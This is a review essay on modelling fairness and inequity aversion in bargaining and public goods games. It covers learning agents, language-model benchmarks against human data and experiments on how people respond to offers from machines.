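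The data also determine the weights only loosely. A proposer's α matters only when the proposer would end up with less than the responder, which almost never happens, and changing it made little difference. A responder with any α between 0.75 and 2 who calculated perfectly would refuse $3 and accept $4. Before evolution began, Hayashida and colleagues had already trained the responders to be more willing to accept larger offers, as people are. They report no test on choices left out of the fit.

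### How fairness could have evolved

Researchers use evolutionary models to study how a population could come to contain people who refuse low offers. According to *The Social Ultimatum Game*, by Chang, Levinboim and Maheswaran, simulated players who learn by trial and error, imitation or inheritance all tend to end up at the self-interested outcome. In 2000, Nowak, Page and Sigmund obtained fair offers by letting proposers find out how a responder had acted before. A responder who refuses a low offer then loses money once but can get better offers later. Chang's group considers it unrealistic to assume that proposers get this information free and meet responders at random.

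In Chang and colleagues' own model, six agents divide sums of 10. They choose whom to make an offer to, and learn what others will accept only by making offers. All begin by insisting on about half. This standard survives if the agents adapt slowly and seldom try lower offers, but one newcomer who makes low offers can undermine it. If agents favour those who have made them offers, they form lasting pairs and keep their standards high, while an agent without a partner comes to accept less. Because all the agents start out fair, the model can show how fairness lasts but not how it began. Chang and colleagues built the model from assumptions about people and planned to run experiments with human subjects afterwards.

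In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) simulated a population of people and AI agents. In the simulation, 100 people always propose and another 100 always respond. Proposers offer either half or a tenth, and responders either insist on half or also accept a tenth. The simulated people tend to copy whoever earns more, while the AI agents never change their strategies.

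Strict AI responders spread fairness much more effectively than generous AI proposers because they make low offers less profitable. Generous proposers pay strict and lenient responders equally, so they give no one a reason to become strict.

When the simulated people copied success very reliably, Song's group found that the population needed at least 58 strict AI responders to become fair. But if all 100 human responders accept an offer of a tenth, a proposer who makes that offer still earns an average of 0.9 × 100/158 = 0.57 with 58 AI responders, compared with 0.5 for a fair offer. Fair offers earn more only when there are over 80 AI responders. With 58, a population that starts out unfair can become fair only if many people copy somebody who earns less than they do, which happens at most about once in a thousand comparisons at this setting. The figure of 58 describes the very long run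 and may be a poor guide to what would happen over a realistic period.

Song and colleagues also tried AI proposers that offer half to strict responders and a tenth to lenient ones. Eight of these were enough in the same setting, because they make it profitable to be strict. This assumes that an AI agent always knows in advance what a person will accept.

The simulated people in this model only imitate others. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites behavioural experiments in which imitation accounted for about 62 percent of strategic choices. It also cites more recent experiments in which people often responded to what others did rather than to what others earned, contrary to the usual assumption.

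Whether a mechanism works can depend on how agents learn. In some simulations where agents imitate one another, cooperation spreads once they can break off contact with bad partners. Defectors run out of partners to exploit, see that cooperators earn more, and copy them. De Jong and Tuyls explain that breaking off contact does not work by itself when agents learn only from their own rewards, because a defector has no information about why its earnings have fallen.

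To find out whether a mechanism that makes simulated agents fair also makes people fair, an experimenter has to test human subjects with and without it. For instance, the experimenter could show proposers a responder's past refusals in one treatment and hide them in another.

### An agent that learns how much to demand

A designer does not need to know how fairness evolved, only whether an agent with a fairness function behaves well. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, built such an agent with the Homo Egualis (Fehr–Schmidt) function. To choose its demand, the agent uses a continuous action learning automaton, a simple program that searches for the number with the best result. The automaton stores a mean *m*, its current best guess, and a standard deviation *s*, which sets how widely it searches. Each round has four steps:

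1. The automaton tries two demands, the mean *m* and a random number *x* drawn from a bell curve around it.
2. The rules of the game determine what each player would receive under each demand.
3. The Homo Egualis function turns these payoffs into utilities. If any player's utility is below zero, that player rejects the division and everyone's utility becomes zero.
4. The automaton compares the utilities of *x* and *m* and moves *m* towards the better one.

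The change in the mean is

0.05 × [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*m*)]/*s* × (*x* − *m*)/*s*.

*m* rises if the higher demand does better and falls if it does worse. The automaton also adjusts *s*, widening its search after a success far from the mean and narrowing it after a success close to the mean. A constant pull also shrinks *s* over time.

In the two-player ultimatum game, only the proposer learns. The responder accepts any offer that gives her a utility of at least zero. De Jong and colleagues divided 100 units and set α = 0.6 and β = 0.3 for both players. By the acceptance formula, the responder then needs at least 27.3, so the proposer can keep at most 72.7.

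This limit creates a problem for the automaton, which works reliably only if utility changes smoothly. The proposer's utility from keeping *x*, when *x* is more than half, is *x* − 0.3(2*x* − 100) = 0.4*x* + 30. It rises to 59.1 at the limit and then drops to zero, because the responder rejects. Suppose *m* is 72.7, *s* has shrunk to 0.1 and the automaton tries 72.8. The formula changes the mean by 0.05 × (−59.1/0.1) × (0.1/0.1), or about −30, so the mean falls from almost the best demand to 43. The jump is larger when *s* is smaller, and de Jong and colleagues saw means as extreme as minus one million. They solved this by limiting the difference in utility to at most *s* in either direction. In the example, the mean then falls by only 0.05.

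The automaton can also get stuck above the limit. If it demands 80 and tries 78, the responder rejects both, so both utilities are zero and nothing changes. De Jong and colleagues therefore gave the lower demand a small artificial reward equal to the difference between the two, here 2, which pulls the mean downwards. The reward reflects the fact that asking for less makes agreement more likely, which the utility function does not capture when the responder rejects both demands.

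The table gives average results for α = 0.6 and β = 0.3. In the larger ultimatum games, players take portions one after another and the last gets what remains. In the Nash bargaining game, both players state their demands at the same time, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100.

| Game | Smallest share a player accepts | Learned division |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, 2 players | 27.3 | 72.3 / 27.7 |
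| Ultimatum, 3 players | 15.8 | 41 / 41 / 18 |
| Ultimatum, 10 players | 4.0 | about 10.5 each, last player 6.7 |
| Ultimatum, 100 players | 0.4 | about 0.98 each, last player 2.2 |
| Nash bargaining, 2 players | 27.3 | 48.2 / 48.2 |

The two-player ultimatum result comes from the original learning rule, without either change. The average is close to the calculated 72.7 and 27.3, but the standard deviation is 5.5. Since the proposer cannot keep more than 72.7 in an accepted division, a few outcomes must have been much worse for the proposer than the average. The changes were needed when two agents learned together. In the Nash bargaining game, agents with the original rule never maintained a valid division in 1,000 runs, while agents with the changed rule did so in every run.

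With three players, the first could have kept about 68 without causing a rejection if the second had settled for 15.8. But both learn at the same time and raise their demands until the third player is close to rejecting. Neither can then gain unless the other demands less. With 100 players, the last has the weakest position but gets more than twice as much as anyone else, because the other 99 each learn to ask for slightly less than they could get.

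### Whether the agents play like people

De Jong and colleagues conclude that their agents can learn to play these games in a "human" way. They argue that the agents reach the divisions predicted by the Homo Egualis function, and that the function describes people adequately. The experiments with the agents test only whether they reach the predicted divisions.

The second part does not hold for the values they chose. They cite an average human offer of about 40 percent, with 16 percent of offers rejected. Their simulated proposer offers 27.7 percent and is rarely rejected once it has learnt the limit. Only 60 percent of the people in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 calibration would accept that offer.

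The difference arises mainly because a single pair of weights represents a whole population. De Jong and colleagues gave every agent the same α and β to make the correct solution easy to calculate, and expected individual values to give very similar results. But a proposer with β = 0.3 who does not know which of the four 1999 types the responder is does best to offer 4/9, or 44 percent. Variety among responders is enough to raise the best offer from 27 percent to slightly above the human average.

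The even split in the Nash bargaining game is closer to what people do, but it is weak evidence for inequity aversion. The agents never used their option to reject a division, and they would have accepted any division that gave both players at least 27.3. When de Jong and colleagues removed this option in games with three or four players, the agents still found and kept a nearly equal division in 93 percent of runs. The game already discourages greed because excessive demands leave everybody with nothing.

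### From bargaining to shared work

De Jong and Tuyls later extended the approach to a public goods game with two players at a time. Each agent contributes up to 10 units, and the game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. They replaced the Homo Egualis function with a simpler one, in which an agent's utility is its own reward minus its partner's, so an agent counts as exploited whenever its partner has contributed less.

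Fining every such partner would not work. Suppose a free rider contributes 2 and then tries 3, while its partner contributes 8. If the partner fines it both times, the free rider learns that 2 is better than 3, because the fine is the same and 2 costs less. De Jong and Tuyls therefore made the chance of a fine depend on the gap between the partners' contributions. If the partners contribute 5 and 3, they earn 1 and 3, and the one who earned less has a 20 percent chance of imposing a fine of 3 on the other. Each extra unit costs the low contributor 0.25 after it gets back its share of the pool, but lowers its expected fine by 0.3, so it does slightly better by contributing more.

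The agents play with neighbours in a network. In one set of runs, a third of them always contributed 10, a third began at zero and a third began at about 7, a level meant to resemble people's. Average contributions rose to about 9, and rose higher when agents could also drop partners who had contributed less. Without the agents that always contributed 10, the population settled at 7, the most cooperative level present at the start. The final level therefore depends on which agents the designer includes. The designer also programs in the willingness to fine others, so the agents do not have to learn to punish at their own expense, which is the hardest step to explain in people.

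*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), by Hughes, Leibo, Tuyls and colleagues, applied inequity aversion to deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network learns from rewards which actions to take. The agents collected apples in small simulated worlds. In one world, apples grew only if an agent spent time cleaning a river instead of collecting. In another, apples grew back only if the agents left enough of them nearby. Hughes and colleagues subtracted Fehr–Schmidt penalties from each agent's reward. They calculated these penalties from rewards smoothed over time, because agents collect apples at different moments.

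A dislike of being ahead helped most when the river needed cleaning, because agents that had collected more than the others became more willing to clean it. Where agents could exhaust the apples, a dislike of being behind helped most, because some agents then fined those who took too many. In both cases the penalties for inequality gave agents an immediate reason to do something that would benefit the group only much later. There were no human players, so the result is evidence about inequity aversion as a training method, not about why people cooperate.

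In much of the later work reviewed by Zheng and colleagues, agents cooperate without any preference for fairness. Many of the studies use Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a score for each action in each situation. After acting, it updates the score using the reward it got and the best score available in the next situation. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they give enough weight to past experience and to future rewards. Their patience leads them to cooperate, as inequity aversion does for Hughes's agents.

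The results also depend on what the agents can observe. Many studies let an agent see only its own last action, although people watch what others do. When the agents in a public goods game could also compare the numbers of cooperators and defectors around them, cooperation required a much smaller multiplier on contributions than in a model based on imitation. A designer who only wants cooperation can therefore get it in several ways, and would need another reason to copy how people behave.

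### From what people do to what agents should do

The designers copy people mainly because they expect users to accept the agent's decisions and groups of agents to achieve more. De Jong and his co-authors tested their agents only against one another, so they were assuming that people would accept them.

An agent that only needs its offers accepted has to predict people, but it does not have to resemble them. In the two-player ultimatum game, the proposer with a β of 0.3 does best by keeping 72.7, and so would a completely selfish proposer facing the same responder. All the fairness in the outcome comes from the responder's threat to refuse. De Jong and Tuyls describe their agents as "just fair enough", meaning that they can maximise their profit against people without giving away more than necessary. This is a sensible aim for the owner of a bargaining program, but a selfish agent has the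 same aim.

Human behaviour also supports more than one standard of fairness. An agent that copied what the Samburu of Kenya give in the dictator game would offer them 40 percent, while one that offered the least they tolerate would offer 6 percent. The data do not determine which standard an agent should follow. Song's proposers that offer a tenth to lenient responders go furthest in basing offers on what people tolerate. They make the simulated population fairer by giving the lowest offers to its least demanding members.

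The argument from group outcomes faces a different objection. In some cities people punish high contributors as well as free riders, so a faithful copy of human punishment could reduce cooperation. De Jong and Tuyls avoid this because their agents fine only partners who contribute less. They say they use the aspects of human behaviour that help agents reach desirable solutions. That is reasonable, but they need a standard for what is desirable before they can select those aspects. In the public goods game, the standard is high contributions, and it does not come from the experiments.

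A designer can instead choose the standard on principle, as researchers in computational social choice do. De Jong and Tuyls discuss the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's payoffs together. In their two-player public goods game, both players earn 5 if both contribute everything, so the product is 25. If only one contributes, that player loses 2.5, which counts as zero and makes the product zero. The product is also zero if nobody contributes. The Nash product therefore favours full contribution, which is also what the designers want. A function that counts only the higher payoff would instead favour having one contributor, because the other player then earns 7.5.

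De Jong and Tuyls object that outsiders may ignore such a standard. That is a good argument for fines, which give even a selfish learner a reason to contribute, but it does not count against the standard itself. A designer could adopt the Nash product as the goal and use human-inspired fines to reach it.

The choice of standard matters more in the ultimatum game. Maximising either the Nash product or the smaller payoff gives an even split, whereas maximising the total payoff does not single out a division, because every accepted division has the same total. De Jong and Tuyls call the even split "possibly overly altruistic". It is too generous for a proposer who could keep 72.7, but an agent that divides money on behalf of both players has no reason to favour the proposer.

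Designers can still learn from evidence about people that a principle will meet resistance. For example, most respondents in the warehouse survey rejected the robot position with the shortest average wait. A designer who believes in minimising the average wait would have to persuade the customers or change the rule, and could not choose between these options from the survey alone.

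## Agents trained on human choices or compared with them

De Jong and Tuyls wrote a utility function by hand and built agents that maximise it. Researchers can instead train a neural network directly on human choices. The network can then predict what people will do without researchers first having to decide whether people dislike inequality, want revenge or misunderstand the game.

### A sharing rule that people voted for

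Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used such networks to look for a popular way to share out a public good. Groups of four played ten rounds, and the experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6, as Fehr and Gächter had done. One player, the head, received 10 coins in every round. The other three, the tail players, each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the version of the game. A program called the referee then divided the pool, and the players had to learn its rule from experience.

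The researchers wrote three rules by hand. If the head player contributes 5 of their 10 coins and each tail player contributes both of theirs, the pool grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | How it divides the pool | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players contribute | 2.5 | 5.0 |

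The liberal egalitarian rule gives the head player little reason to contribute. In this example he ends the round with 7.5 coins but would have had 10 if he had kept everything. When tail players had 2 or 4 coins, head players' contributions stayed flat under this rule, while tail players quickly learned to contribute more.

To find a better rule, the researchers first trained virtual players on about 4,000 records from pilot games. Each is a neural network with a memory of earlier rounds. It predicts one person's next contribution from everyone's coins, contributions and payouts. A second network then learned a redistribution rule by trial and error, and was rewarded when the virtual players voted for its rule over a rival.

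Finally, new human subjects played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and voted for the rule they wanted to play again for money. A rule that got three of the group's four votes had a 75 percent chance of being played again, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

| Rival to the learned rule | Votes cast | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
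| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on self-interested virtual players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62% |

The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. It won 64.5 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule when everyone had 10 coins, but 47.4 percent under the most unequal conditions, which is not reliably different from a tie.

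The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. Their payouts depended less on players' contributions than the learned rule's did, and they paid too little to tail players who contributed a large share of the little they had.

Koster's group trained a second rule in the same way as the one based on human data, but with virtual players that maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal sums, this second rule paid mainly those who had started with less. Real players who had started with more soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. When all four players started with 10 coins, the two rules were nearly identical and split the vote almost evenly, so the human data helped only when players started with unequal sums.

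The method still relies on some hand-written assumptions. The virtual players vote by a formula that the researchers chose because it predicted votes best in the pilot games. The formula depends on a player's own payouts, divided by that player's starting coins, and not on what others receive. An extra coin therefore counts five times as much for a player who starts with 2 coins as for one who starts with 10. Tail players also hold three of the four votes. Most players preferred the learned rule, but, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge, a majority can prefer a rule that is unfair to the minority.

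### Rules tested on people again and again

*Deep mechanism design*, a later review by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), describes a circular problem with this method. Designing a good rule requires a good model of people, but the virtual players imitate people who played under earlier rules. Nobody knows how people will respond to the new rule until it exists.

HCMD-zero, a later method, alternates between experiments with people and simulation. People first play two games under a random rule and vote for the one they preferred. Researchers train virtual players on these data, use those players to train a better rule, and test that rule on new people. After about seven cycles, the method produced a rule that was more popular than strong alternatives designed by humans. It doesn't need hand-written rival rules for training.

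Another successor trains the virtual players to adapt quickly to each version of the rule, while the rule changes slowly over many groups of players. This prevents the training from fitting the rule to behaviour that has already changed. The resulting rule encouraged virtual players to contribute, and it carried over to new groups of people who played for money.

Tacchetti and colleagues warn that imitation can fail badly in conditions unlike its training data. For example, a network trained only on groups that settled on low contributions has no basis for predicting when a group will switch to high ones. Estimating people's utility functions has a similar weakness, because people rarely make the choices that would reveal their preferences most clearly. A modeller who replaces α and β with a network therefore still needs out-of-sample tests.

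### Language models that predict human choices

Koster's virtual players can play only one game. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) presents Centaur, a language model meant to predict people's choices in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. To build it, Binz and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

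Binz's group found that Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did in nearly every experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure, and in kinds of task missing from the training data, including economic games.

Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of human thinking. Bowers and colleagues (2025) pointed out that it can recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven. Liu and Ding (2025) removed or replaced the instructions for several tasks and found that Centaur still often predicted choices better than the cognitive models, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the choices themselves. This would be a serious weakness in a model of fairness. The instructions state the payoffs, so a designer could not rely on such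 a model to predict what people will do when the payoffs change.

Jackson and colleagues give GPT-4.1 short trait profiles instead of retraining it. They fitted the profiles to 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people and found that three traits, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust, were enough to match human behaviour closely. They could leave out altruism and fairness, even though some of the games involve another player's payoff.

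This does not show that people are indifferent to fairness, because GPT-4.1 may already make generous choices by default, whatever the profile contains. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not establish people's motives, because the language model that turns a profile into a choice is a black box.

### Language models in the standard games

Other researchers compare language models with human data. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models on SILICA, a set of games with published human results. In the public goods game, four copies of a model played ten rounds with 20 points each and a marginal return of 0.4. A model matched people if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between its average and the human average lay within 10 percentage points of zero for contributions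 and within 5 for ultimatum offers.

| Player | Contribution, round 1 | Contribution, round 10 | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (yardstick) | 50% | 15% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% | 50% |
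| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% | 22% |
| Phi-3 mini | 53% | 79% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 78% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% | 47% |
| R1-Distill 7B | – | – | 20% |

Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched the human average contribution in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and three did not change. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions declined as people's did, but they started at 15 percent, which did not match the human average. In the same game, contributions by a simple program that follows the rule of conditional cooperation fell from 48 to 7 percent, much closer to the human pattern than those of any language model.

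Even the first-round matches are only between averages. Groups of Qwen3-14B contributed half in every run, while between a fifth and a third of the people in the Zurich studies were free riders.

The missing decline in contributions is a much clearer difference between the models and people than the ultimatum results, which depend more on the human average used for comparison. Only Qwen2.5-14B came close enough to an average of 40 percent to count as matching it. But Güth and Kocher put the average at 40 to 50 percent, and seven of the twelve models fall in that range.

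Punishment also had a different effect than Fehr and Gächter found. When copies of a model could pay to fine one another, final contributions fell in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on fines. This is only a correlation, but it shows that a designer should not use these models to forecast how people will respond to a system of fines.

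Some models also changed their behaviour when the prompt was altered but its information stayed the same. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less often when Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order. Such large shifts were uncommon. Alterations of this kind had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the prompt's content had a significant effect in 56 of 111.

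The study is a single-author preprint, and all twelve models are open-weight and small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. R1-Distill, the only one trained specifically to reason, completed only part of the tests. Bin Tareaf accepts that the results do not establish how frontier models behave. The human comparison data are also narrow, since they come mainly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel.

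### A response to incentives or a remembered result

Language models have probably been trained on text about the ultimatum game, so a model that rejects 20 points out of 100 may be repeating a published result rather than responding to the payoffs. Bin Tareaf tested this by giving the responder 40 points for a rejection. A responder that maximizes its points should then reject any offer below 40, while one that repeats the finding that people reject less than about a third would still accept 33 or 37.

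The two explanations predict different answers only for offers between about 30 and 40 points. When the models bargained with copies of themselves, seven of the nine never received such an offer. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50 points, with 20 games at each offer, under both the ordinary and the altered payoffs.

R1-Distill was the only model whose threshold matched the altered payoffs. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in over 95 percent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two models moved their thresholds in the right direction and two in the wrong one. Three had no clear threshold under the altered payoffs. One of these, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, even when rejecting would have earned it 40 points instead of 10.

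Qwen3-32B looks most like a case of memory. It had no threshold in the ordinary game but had one at about 30 in the altered game, close to the usual human threshold. It accepted 33 and 37 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. It did something similar in a prisoner's dilemma that Bin Tareaf had altered so that cooperating always earned more. It cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32 percent of the final rounds, as people often do when defecting earns more.

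A model's choices can follow the altered payoffs even if it weighs fairness. Suppose that after a rejection the responder gets 40 points and the proposer gets nothing. A responder with α = 1 and β = 0.6 then has a utility of 40 − 0.6 × 40 = 16 from rejecting, and *s* − (100 − 2*s*) = 3*s* − 100 from accepting an offer of *s* points, so she accepts anything above about 39. For the four types in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 calibration, the thresholds are 40, 40, 39 and 46. On Bin Tareaf's schedule, three of these types could give the same answers as a selfish responder. The altered game therefore tests whether a model responds to incentives, but it is a poor test of inequality aversion.

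### Fitting alpha and beta to a language model

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated both weights for Google's Gemma-7B. The model played the ultimatum game 100 times for each sum, with sums of 2 to 10 units and offers in whole units. They calculated α = 0.454 from the lowest offer that Gemma accepted more than half the time, and β = 0.542 from its average offer.

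They also report that Gemma accepts any positive offer, which is inconsistent with an α of 0.454. A responder with that α rejects shares below 0.454/(1 + 2 × 0.454), or about 24 percent, so it would refuse 1 unit out of a total of 5 or more. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 implies an α of 0.125 or less, and an α of zero would fit just as well.

Small sums reveal little about α. When there are only 3 units to divide, anyone with an α of 1 or less accepts an offer of 1 unit. The estimate of 0.454 may be too high because it combines results from sums of different sizes.

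The estimate of β is no more secure. A proposer with a β above 0.5 offers half the sum, rounded down to a whole unit, which averages about 46 percent over sums of 2 to 10. Gemma's average offers were 46 to 48 percent in the versions where the prompt gave the players a gender. These offers are compatible with a β of 0.542, but also with a β of 0.9 or with a selfish proposer who expects low offers to be rejected.

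Corazzini and colleagues conclude that Gemma reverses the human pattern, because its β is larger than its α. That may be true, since its α must be low if it accepts every offer. But the reversal would not set Gemma apart from people as clearly as they suggest, because many of the people in Blanco's study also had a β larger than their α.

In the dictator game, where fear of rejection plays no part, Llama 3.1 8B gave away 46.4 percent of its endowment on average, compared with about 28 percent for people (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*). It gave 49.1 percent when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1 percent when described as selfish.

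Zhang and colleagues then found the parts of the model's internal activity that differed between the generous and selfish versions. When they shifted that activity in the generous direction, the model gave more as a dictator, contributed more to a public good, and demanded more as a responder in the ultimatum game. A stronger preference for equal splits would explain both the increased giving and the higher demands. Simple altruism would not, because a responder who cares more about the proposer's income should accept lower offers. The same shift hardly affected the model's answers to three reasoning puzzles, so it did not simply make the model produce larger numbers.

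### Preferences and decision errors

A model's choices can also be a poor guide to its preferences if it reasons badly. A low contribution may reflect a preference for only its own money, or a failure to predict how its partner will react in later rounds. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate preferences from poor reasoning. They fitted a utility function together with five kinds of imperfect choice: imprecision, neglect of future payoffs, planning only one round ahead, a habit of repeating or avoiding the last action, and random lapses.

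The utility function includes the model's own money, its partner's money, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. One weight, here called *h*, sets how much the partner's money counts relative to the model's own. At *h* = 0 only its own money matters, and at *h* = 0.5 both matter equally. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.5 to the contributor and 0.7 to the partner. If we leave out inequality and the environment, contributing it changes utility by an amount proportional to

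(1 − *h*) × (0.5 − 1) + *h* × 0.7 = 1.2*h* − 0.5.

The model should therefore contribute everything if *h* is above about 0.42 and nothing if it is below.

Abels and colleagues tested three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, which are newer and mostly larger than those in SILICA. They first gave the models 15 kinds of choice task, such as dividing money between oneself and another person. Ten were established tests, and the researchers designed the other five. The models then played a public goods game and two other social dilemmas against a partner that followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt.

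Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their partner's money about as much as their own in the choice tasks, so *h* was about 0.5. In the games, *h* was close to zero. The difference remained in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, so short-sighted planning cannot fully explain it. Dislike of inequality was close to zero in both settings.

Abels and colleagues argue that researchers should not assume that inequity aversion estimated from a language model's dictator-style choices carries over to games, and they cite a 2026 study by Cook and colleagues that makes such estimates. This is a problem for anyone who uses these choices to measure a model's fairness and then lets it bargain or share work. But the models may also have been less generous in the games because their partner followed a fixed rule. People, too, contribute less when they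 know their partners are computers.

Estimates from one game carried over reasonably well to the others. A model fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a benchmark based on the agent's instructions and the assumption that it would follow them perfectly.

Those instructions came from 24 profiles that told the models in ordinary language what to value. The models followed extreme instructions well, and those told to care only about equality had an average inequality weight of 0.98 in the games, against a target of 1. Their choices largely failed to reflect finer distinctions. The average estimated weight on money was 0.47 when the target was a third and 0.48 when it was a half. A designer can therefore make a language model strongly egalitarian by telling it to be, but should not expect it to follow a precise compromise between equality and money.

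Abels and colleagues concede that their method cannot uniquely separate preferences from errors, because different combinations of the two can explain the same choices. Their function also gives the same weight to being behind and being ahead, so they cannot use it to estimate α and β separately.

### When the experiments are in the training data

A language model may match the human average only because it memorised the published experiments from its training data. Memorisation does not fully explain the SILICA results, however, because almost none of the models reproduced the decline in contributions, which is as well known as the first-round average. Bin Tareaf also asked the models which experiment the instructions came from, and their ability to recognise it did not predict how they played.

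A simpler possibility is that many of these models tend to choose the middle of the range. People contribute close to half in the first round of a public goods game and offer not far from half in the ultimatum game, so a model that chooses the middle resembles them in both. It resembles them much less in the dictator game, where none of the twelve models in SILICA matched the human average.

Researchers can easily pick the wrong explanation for a model's behavior, as Bin Tareaf found in another game. Twenty-four copies of a model had to settle on one name from a list of ten, and several models agreed from the first round. Every copy had seen the names in the same order, which made the agreement look like a remembered result. When each copy got its own shuffled list, most models still agreed on a name but took longer, which suggests that they did have to coordinate.

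Matching human choices in a well-known game is of little practical use, because the designer can look up the human data. Language models would be more useful for predicting behaviour in games that nobody has run, where there is no published result to have memorised. *General Social Agents* (2025) reports such a test, using eight newly invented three-player games. The researchers registered the experiment and the settings of their language-model agents before collecting any human choices. In each game, a participant chose between two ways of paying herself and two others.

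People split fairly evenly between the options in most of these games, so an agent that flipped a coin would have matched the human averages there. In one game, however, everybody made the same choice. New games prevent an agent from relying on remembered results, but they are a demanding test only if people clearly favour one option, or if the agent has to predict which people will choose which option. Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game could be such a test if people played it too, because their answers would show whether human thresholds move to about 40.

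## Experiments in which people face or train machines

Nearly all the data designers have on fairness come from games between people, but a bargaining agent takes the place of one of the two people. People contribute less to a public good when they play with computers than when they play with other people, so a designer cannot assume that they will respond to a machine's offer as they would to a person's.

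### Low offers from a computer

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), Sanfey and four co-authors gave responders the same unfair offers from people and from a computer. Responders accepted more of the computer's offers. Sanfey's group argued that a low offer from a person provokes more negative emotion than the same offer from a computer.

In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) point out a flaw in this comparison. Responders could not tell whether the computer chose at random or followed an algorithm that simulated human behaviour. People accept unequal splits more readily when chance produces them, so the responders may have been lenient because nobody had intended the low offer. They might not be lenient towards a machine that visibly chooses its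 offers.

In an earlier experiment, de Melo's group described the computers as acting "intentionally, just like other people". Responders then accepted unfair offers from computers and people equally often, but proposers still offered more to people. Participants felt more guilt towards people than towards computers, but unfair offers from either made them equally envious. In the Fehr–Schmidt function, guilt corresponds roughly to β and envy to α. If this result holds generally, a modeller could keep the human α for people who receive a machine's offers, but would need a lower β for people who make offers to a machine.

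Newer experiments have produced conflicting results about responders. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 548 people in two experiments respond to 12 offers from an AI and 12 from a person, and found no significant difference between responses to the two. Both kinds of partner appeared only as simple icons, which may have provoked little feeling towards either.

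*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) covers five games in which a language model sometimes decided in place of a participant, either because the participant had delegated the decision or because of a random draw. People who faced the AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports that, in the ultimatum game, these people raised the minimum offer they would accept. It also describes a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) in which people refused low offers more often from an AI than from a person, and reported more negative emotions after them.

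Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that an unfair offer from a modern AI may provoke emotions that an offer from an older computer did not. The dates of the experiments fit this explanation, but in a 2013 experiment by Torta's group, cited by Treiman and colleagues, people already refused unfair offers more often from a computer than from a person. The studies also differ in how they presented the machine and whether the game was repeated, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of better technology.

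### Who gets the machine's money

Inequity aversion depends on comparing one's own payoff with someone else's. Suppose a machine offers 2 units out of 10 to a responder with α = 1. If another person receives the remaining 8, accepting gives her a utility of 2 − 6 = −4, so she refuses. If nobody receives them, accepting gives her a utility of 2, so she accepts. The same α can therefore lead her to respond differently to identical offers.

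Experiments differ in who receives the machine's winnings. *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan*, which describes a brain-imaging dataset, reports that players were told the computer's winnings would return to the laboratory's funds. A player might or might not count the laboratory as someone who is ahead. De Melo's agents instead represented other participants, who would receive the money. Responders accepted unfair offers from these agents about as often as from people, as an outcome-based model predicts when a human benefits either way.

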